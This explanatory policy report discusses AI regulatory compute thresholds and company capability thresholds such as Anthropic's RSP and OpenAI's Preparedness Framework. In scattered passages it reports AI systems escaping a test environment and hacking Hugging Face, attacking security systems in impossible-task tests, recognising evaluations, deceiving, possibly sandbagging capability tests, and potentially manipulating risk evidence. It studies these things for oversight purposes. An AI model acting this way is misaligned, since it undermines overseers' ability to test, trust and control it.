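Finally, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if either asks for an extension). The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. This is much easier than amending the Act, and no single member state can veto it.

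Article 51 provides a way to correct both kinds of threshold error. A provider can rebut the presumption if its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But the second correction depends on the Commission noticing the model, since providers below 10^25 FLOP have no duty to notify the Commission.

### How the Commission counts

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what counts towards the total. The Act's preamble already included pre-training (the long first stage, on huge amounts of text), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks or behaviour. Under the guidelines, a provider can estimate from the model's design, as in the example above, or from the hardware:

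Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40 per cent of that. Training therefore uses 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold of 10^25.

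The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. That margin matters for a model near a threshold, though it is small compared with the tenfold gaps between the thresholds in different laws.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification that takes 1.2 × 10^25 makes the company a provider, but one that takes 2 × 10^24 does not. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for what it changed. Three months before the guidelines appeared, Kumar and Manning had pointed out that covering such companies could raise the number of regulated models. The one-third test limits that increase, but it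 rests on the assumption that a modification with little compute makes little difference to risk.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law applies to developers once they start a run that they intend to take past the threshold. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

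Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
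|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Can a developer rebut its classification? | Yes | No |
| Can an authority add a model below the line? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |

An early version of SB 53 was more flexible. As of July 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. By September, legislators had removed that power in response to opponents and had raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

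New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses a threshold of 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as one of three state laws on frontier AI, along with those of California and Illinois.

The state laws may not last in their present form. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting AI laws, including California's. California, meanwhile, is seeking stricter rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations the state released in November 2026 for mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdown powers and baseline standards for all AI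 companies. If the legislature applied those standards to every company, the 10^26 threshold would matter less.

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This widely reported failure is weak evidence about the law's 10^26 compute threshold, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents separately from frontier models. A model can be well over 10^26 and still cause an incident that nobody has to report. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

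### More and more models above the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the industry's computation for AI, with a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval for 2028.

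| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models that pass the EU threshold each year also grows, from a median estimate of 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A rule the EU wrote for a handful of leading models could therefore cover well over a hundred within a few years, and the EU's AI Office would need many more staff to supervise them properly.

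These counts cover models worldwide, so they don't directly predict the AI Office's caseload. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and some models that generate only images or video may not count as general-purpose. The counts may also be too low, because the forecast draws on a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones. Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent intervals. This is a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

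They also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a rule covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, but developers would find planning harder because a rival's very large training run could raise the threshold and change which models it covers.

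A draft US federal safety bill has raised the same worry about catching too much. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and which he said Anthropic had written. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and said the costs would fall on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

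### Frontier models below the line

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and says an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

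SB 53's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes most of one leading developer's releases in the law's first year. The practical effect is probably smaller, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has company-wide duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's strongest models may well have exceeded 10^26. Even then, the law requires a transparency report only for the models above the threshold.

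The statement is less conclusive for the EU, because a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold but well above the EU's. Kaplan's figures also weaken Sacks's argument that 10^25 is far from the frontier, because some frontier models must have used less than ten times that much compute. The figures cast some doubt on Kumar and Manning's forecast too, since its data rely largely on outside estimates of compute. If those estimates are also too high for other developers, fewer models have passed each threshold than the database suggests.

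### How efficiency erodes a fixed number

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations today using less than 3 per cent of the compute that triggers SB 53 and less than a third of the EU's threshold.

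The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites older work on models from 2012 to 2023 that found a threefold gain each year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
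|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The higher rates are contested. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objected that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would look very efficient by comparison, even if the best methods had improved more slowly. The MIRI estimate also includes gains from later stages of training, which most of the older work left out. Even at the lowest rate in the table, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take about a ninth as many in two years.

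Lawmakers who want to supervise only the leading developers should raise the compute threshold as training budgets grow, but those who want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it as training needs less compute. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests raising the threshold. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. On that reading, California should lower its threshold. But a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 would cover many more models than the 165 that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25, and most of them would probably be harmless.

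### Fine-tuning, distillation, expansion and computation at use

Writers on compute thresholds describe several common practices that weaken the link between training compute and capability. Existing rules count some of them and ignore others:

- **Fine-tuning** can add a good deal of ability for little compute. The EU and California both count it when the original developer does it, but another company's fine-tuning usually falls below the EU's one-third test.
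- **Distillation** trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The EU counts computation that a developer uses to generate training data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.
- **Model expansion** starts a larger model from one that a developer has already trained. California's count includes the earlier training as well as the later modifications.
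- **More computation at use** lets a finished model work on each question for longer. None of these laws counts it, because it happens after training.

Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they expand old models to avoid paying for the same training twice. A model that ends up below a threshold for these ordinary engineering reasons is a case of innovation. It is boundary-gaming only if the developer chose the method to stay below the threshold.

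There is no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model under a training-compute threshold to avoid a legal duty. Nvidia, by contrast, openly designed chips to fit the export limits. Anthropic's models below 10^26 are unlikely examples. Using less compute saves the company money regardless of the law, and if Sacks is right about who wrote the federal bill, Anthropic is asking for a threshold ten times lower than California's.

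The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no developer has limited training compute to stay under a threshold. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the duties it adds are light compared with losing the Chinese chip market, so AI developers have had less reason to avoid it than chip makers had to avoid export controls. Avoidance would also be harder to detect. Chip makers publish data sheets, but few AI companies publish their training compute, and outsiders can't tell whether a company limited compute to save money or to avoid a rule.

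### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who in November 2026 had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a closer measure of capability than compute, because a more efficient training method lowers loss even when compute stays the same.

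Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

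The summary gives examples of the first problem, using an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

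Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than a single number. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. These measures would identify a capable model trained with too little compute to meet a threshold. However, nobody can test how well a model evades monitoring until it exists. The measures are also meant for companies that want to coordinate their pace, and a law based on them would need agreed tests and someone to run them.

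Kaplan's objections apply only partly to compute thresholds. The EU and California count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so more reinforcement learning raises a model's compute total, although not in proportion to the capability gained. The worry about pushing development in a new direction applies better, because a limit on training compute gives developers a reason to seek gains from computation done when the model is used, which the laws don't count.

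### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use better evidence to decide what each developer must do. The filter can be crude as long as crossing the threshold has modest consequences. If the developer only has to notify an office and run some tests, flagging a harmless model by mistake does little damage.

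This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, especially in the EU, where a provider can rebut the presumption. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could also lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some of them, as the number of covered models grows. SB 53 already does something similar by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

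The filter argument is weaker for capable models below the threshold, because they never get a closer look. A regulator that tests only models above the threshold won't learn which ones it missed unless a company or an outside researcher reports them. The Commission can at least respond to such a report by designating the model, but California can't, so it relies on a threshold that only the legislature can change.

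Critics have not shown that another measure would work better before training begins, when a regulator has no benchmark results or red-team reports to consult and can't easily check a company's own forecast of capability. Kaplan, who credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A very large training run therefore remains a good reason to examine a developer closely, though it is becoming harder to justify overlooking a developer because its training runs are small.

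## How AI capability thresholds are measured and who decides they are met

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sort their models by capability, such as whether a model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon, rather than by training compute. The companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

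A company has to test a model and then decide what the results mean, because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. This differs from chemical control lists, where a chemist can compare a molecule with a family entry and say whether it belongs.

### The three schemes

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

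| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its existing filters, vetted access, bug bounties and protection against theft of the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting threats |
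| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue far stronger security, log all critical AI development and publish risk reports with outside review |

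For each threshold, Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

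Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has a single cyber level, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help an attacker gets beyond what was possible without generative AI. OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, whereas DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's level.

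Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In 2025 its policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the cyber category. The company still runs cyber tests, but a model whose hacking ability put it in OpenAI's strictest tier would trigger no cyber duties under Anthropic's policy.

Executives make the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations,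 the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

Accounts conflict about who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### From test scores to a classification

OpenAI has described how it classified GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, the company determined that the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It had not finished testing, but OpenAI said early results were too strong to rule out Critical. It tightened security and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools while the tests continued.

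OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stages of testing that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of cyber ability. A perfect score can't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model. Finally, experts had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

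None of these tests measures the threshold directly, because it refers to "many" well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's staff had to infer from success on a few demanding targets that the model would succeed on many others. That inference is reasonable, but another company could use the same wording and demand more evidence.

The results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI measured Astra with the access it planned to give defensive security workers, because the ordinary public settings would have hidden some of what the model could do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason before answering. It judged there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

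OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The process took 27 days from the first warning. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development during that time, though some of the delay was a response to the separate Hugging Face break-in.

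OpenAI's top tier is much less restrictive than Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the company can sell a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough. The same leadership decides both how a model is classified and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The decision concerned only this higher threshold because Anthropic already treated an earlier model as having reached the lower one, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

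That threshold is hard to test as worded. To meet it, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes to do what would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. No responsible tester would ask a team to build such a weapon, so evaluators must rely on safer, partial tasks and on experts' opinions about what the results imply.

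A safety margin can compensate for some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before larger models reached a threshold. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It then dropped the number because the science of testing could not support such confident predictions. The revised policy required a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, which left the size of the margin to judgement.

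In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's own account partly supports this doubt. In 2024 it considered the missing buffer a minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, and said it might need numerical predictions later. If progress stopped being smooth, a run of reassuring results would be weak evidence about the next model.

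Tests on a finished model could still detect an unforeseen jump in capability. If the developer tests each model before release, the warning may come early enough to keep a dangerous ability from the public. Such testing is less useful against theft or misuse inside the company, because the model already exists by the time anyone learns what it can do.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The drafters of chemical schedules never had this problem, because a chemical is as toxic in a laboratory as it is anywhere else.

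*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. This makes the model's good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

But the figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, only that it considered the possibility, and it doesn't show that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Nor does it show whether the model can tell tests from real work, which would require a comparison with real tasks. Suppose that in 96 of 100 tests a model raises the possibility that it is being tested. If it does the same in 90 of 100 real tasks, it is suspicious of nearly everything and can hardly adapt its behaviour to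 tests alone. If it does so in only 5 of 100 real tasks, it can tell the two apart well enough to behave differently in each.

Other results are open to the same doubt. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible tasks, along with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, which may be right, but Astra could also have held back because it recognised the trap. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for behaviour such as deception and found it in 14 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better, which the researchers think may mean that models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them.

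The main worry in testing for capability thresholds is that a model might perform below its true ability. A model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. Astra, for example, could not have found previously unknown flaws by bluffing or repeating memorised answers. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, such as Anthropic's biology decision, is therefore less secure than a finding that it has. However, the 96 per cent figure comes from tests of behaviour, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back in tests of its biological knowledge.

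Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It warns in its policy that AI systems capable of automating research might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. Anyone relying on the assessment would then have to consider whether those systems had influenced it.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has found its threshold for automated research particularly hard to apply. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

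A company can cross the present version in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
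- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR, a non-profit evaluator, was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative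 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR's broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

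Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

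An example in Anthropic's policy helps show how wide this range is. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, doubling the rate fits two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The table applies the same arithmetic to the other estimates, assuming they measure the same kind of progress.

| Rate of progress compared with normal | Equivalent increase in one year |
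|---|---|
| 1.1, the low end of METR's range | 11-fold |
| 1.4, with other companies' models included | 22-fold |
| 1.97, implied by Anthropic's indicator | 76-fold |
| 2, the threshold | 81-fold |
| 2.9, the high end of METR's range | 585-fold |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. When a measurement is this imprecise, the classification depends mostly on who has to prove what. A company that waits for clear evidence before declaring the threshold crossed will do so much later than one that declares it crossed as soon as it can't rule that out.

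On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing (the document US companies submit before offering shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The words "observe or expect" allowed it to use that basis. Anthropic accepted the duties that follow from crossing the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong about the models it had then.

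Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's main new obligation is to obtain a full outside review of any risk report that it redacts significantly before publication. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Anthropic doesn't have to stop development, but the policy requires it to delay development in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether those circumstances apply. Some of the other planned measures were under way before the declaration, including the security research projects, which Anthropic had launched by April.

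### Learning or loosening

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023 and publishes a log of the changes. The most significant ones are below, with the company's reasons.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing instead of stricter safeguards | Those abilities did not need the stricter safeguards |
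| October 2024 | The interval between full rounds of testing doubled to six months | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| March 2025 | The AI research threshold became two, and a weapons threshold for moderately resourced states was added | To clarify which abilities needed stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | The security standard then being prepared no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats in question did not warrant it |
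| February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans were separated from its recommendations for the industry | One company can't control the total risk |
| April 2026 | "Double" now clearly meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons was reworded | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer counted, even if AI had prevented a sharper slowdown | The threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement |

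OpenAI has made fewer formal revisions. It adopted its first framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the 2025 version added separate safeguards reports, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews alongside the capabilities reports. In August 2026 the company announced another revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework had to cover more than release because developing and testing powerful models inside the company had itself become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets out early guidelines for the evidence developers should assemble before continuing a major training run.

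Critics say safety commitments are loosening, and their best evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2025 version still allowed deployment only if a model was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now says it can't commit to unilaterally following the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

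Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, which could make the world less safe. It says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The strategic argument may be sound, but the new policy is still less binding than the old one, and people who joined or supported Anthropic because of the earlier commitment have lost something they relied on.

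The smaller changes look more like learning. Several removed ambiguities or replaced tests that had stopped working, and some gave outsiders more power. Since April 2026, for instance, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report. The two recent changes to the AI research threshold made it harder to cross, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. But Anthropic declared the threshold crossed only four months after the second change, which makes it unlikely that the company was rewriting the definition to avoid that result.

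The February rewrite may also have made the November declaration easier, because a company has less reason to resist a classification that could no longer stop its work. If so, the softer duties made the classification more candid but also less important.

Whatever the motives, these schemes let an AI company game a boundary by changing the limit itself, which Nvidia couldn't do because the government wrote the limits its chips had to fit. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see that a threshold has changed but can't prevent the change.

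### Proposals for common thresholds

Different thresholds also make companies hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues cite an earlier METR survey of 12 companies' safety policies, which found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies often use private tests, so outsiders can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with weak or vague thresholds can then claim to meet the same commitments as a stricter rival and pressure that rival to relax its thresholds.

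They propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, which would leave any company free to be stricter. For misuse, they would measure expected harm per year:

Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose that criminals attempt one kind of cyber attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm would be $45 million, so the model would add $25 million. The researchers then adjust this added harm for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to approved users cut it to a fifth, it would be $5 million. Making the weights downloadable could raise it above $25 million, because users can remove the safeguards.

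This method would let a regulator compare a powerful model under tight control with a weaker one that anyone can download, but its inputs are weak. For cyber attacks, the researchers call their own values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of release conditions illustrative. Even the total harm from cybercrime is uncertain, estimated at about $500 billion a year with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

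They think agreement is feasible on OpenAI's High cyber level and DeepMind's single level, which describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. For AI research, they propose comparing the pace of progress with an earlier trend, much as Anthropic does. They conclude that such a minimum would already cover the language of all three companies.

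A common threshold would also need to specify how much computation a model may use during a test. A model that gets ten times as many attempts, or ten times as long to reason, may pass a test it would otherwise fail. Without a specified amount, two companies could apply the same written threshold to equally capable models and classify them differently. The tester's budget would also have to resemble what a real attacker could afford, and the same money buys more computation every year.

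According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of limits and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes letting developers classify their own models as fast but lacking independent verification, and thresholds set by regulators as authoritative but slow and coarse. It recommends that an independent body certify each model's tier. Anthropic's policy likewise says that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's own executives make that decision.

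## Which parts of list-based control carry over to AI tiers

Researchers who compare AI with older control regimes disagree about what the comparison teaches. Wasil and colleagues studied international institutions and agreements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification and a governing body with technical experts who could spot breakthroughs and adapt the rules. They also expect inspection to conflict with secrecy, because the United States once rejected a plan for verifying the biological weapons ban, citing concerns about proprietary information. One of their cases suggests a limit to verification, since IAEA inspectors confirmed Iran's violation only after an Iranian opposition group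 exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002.

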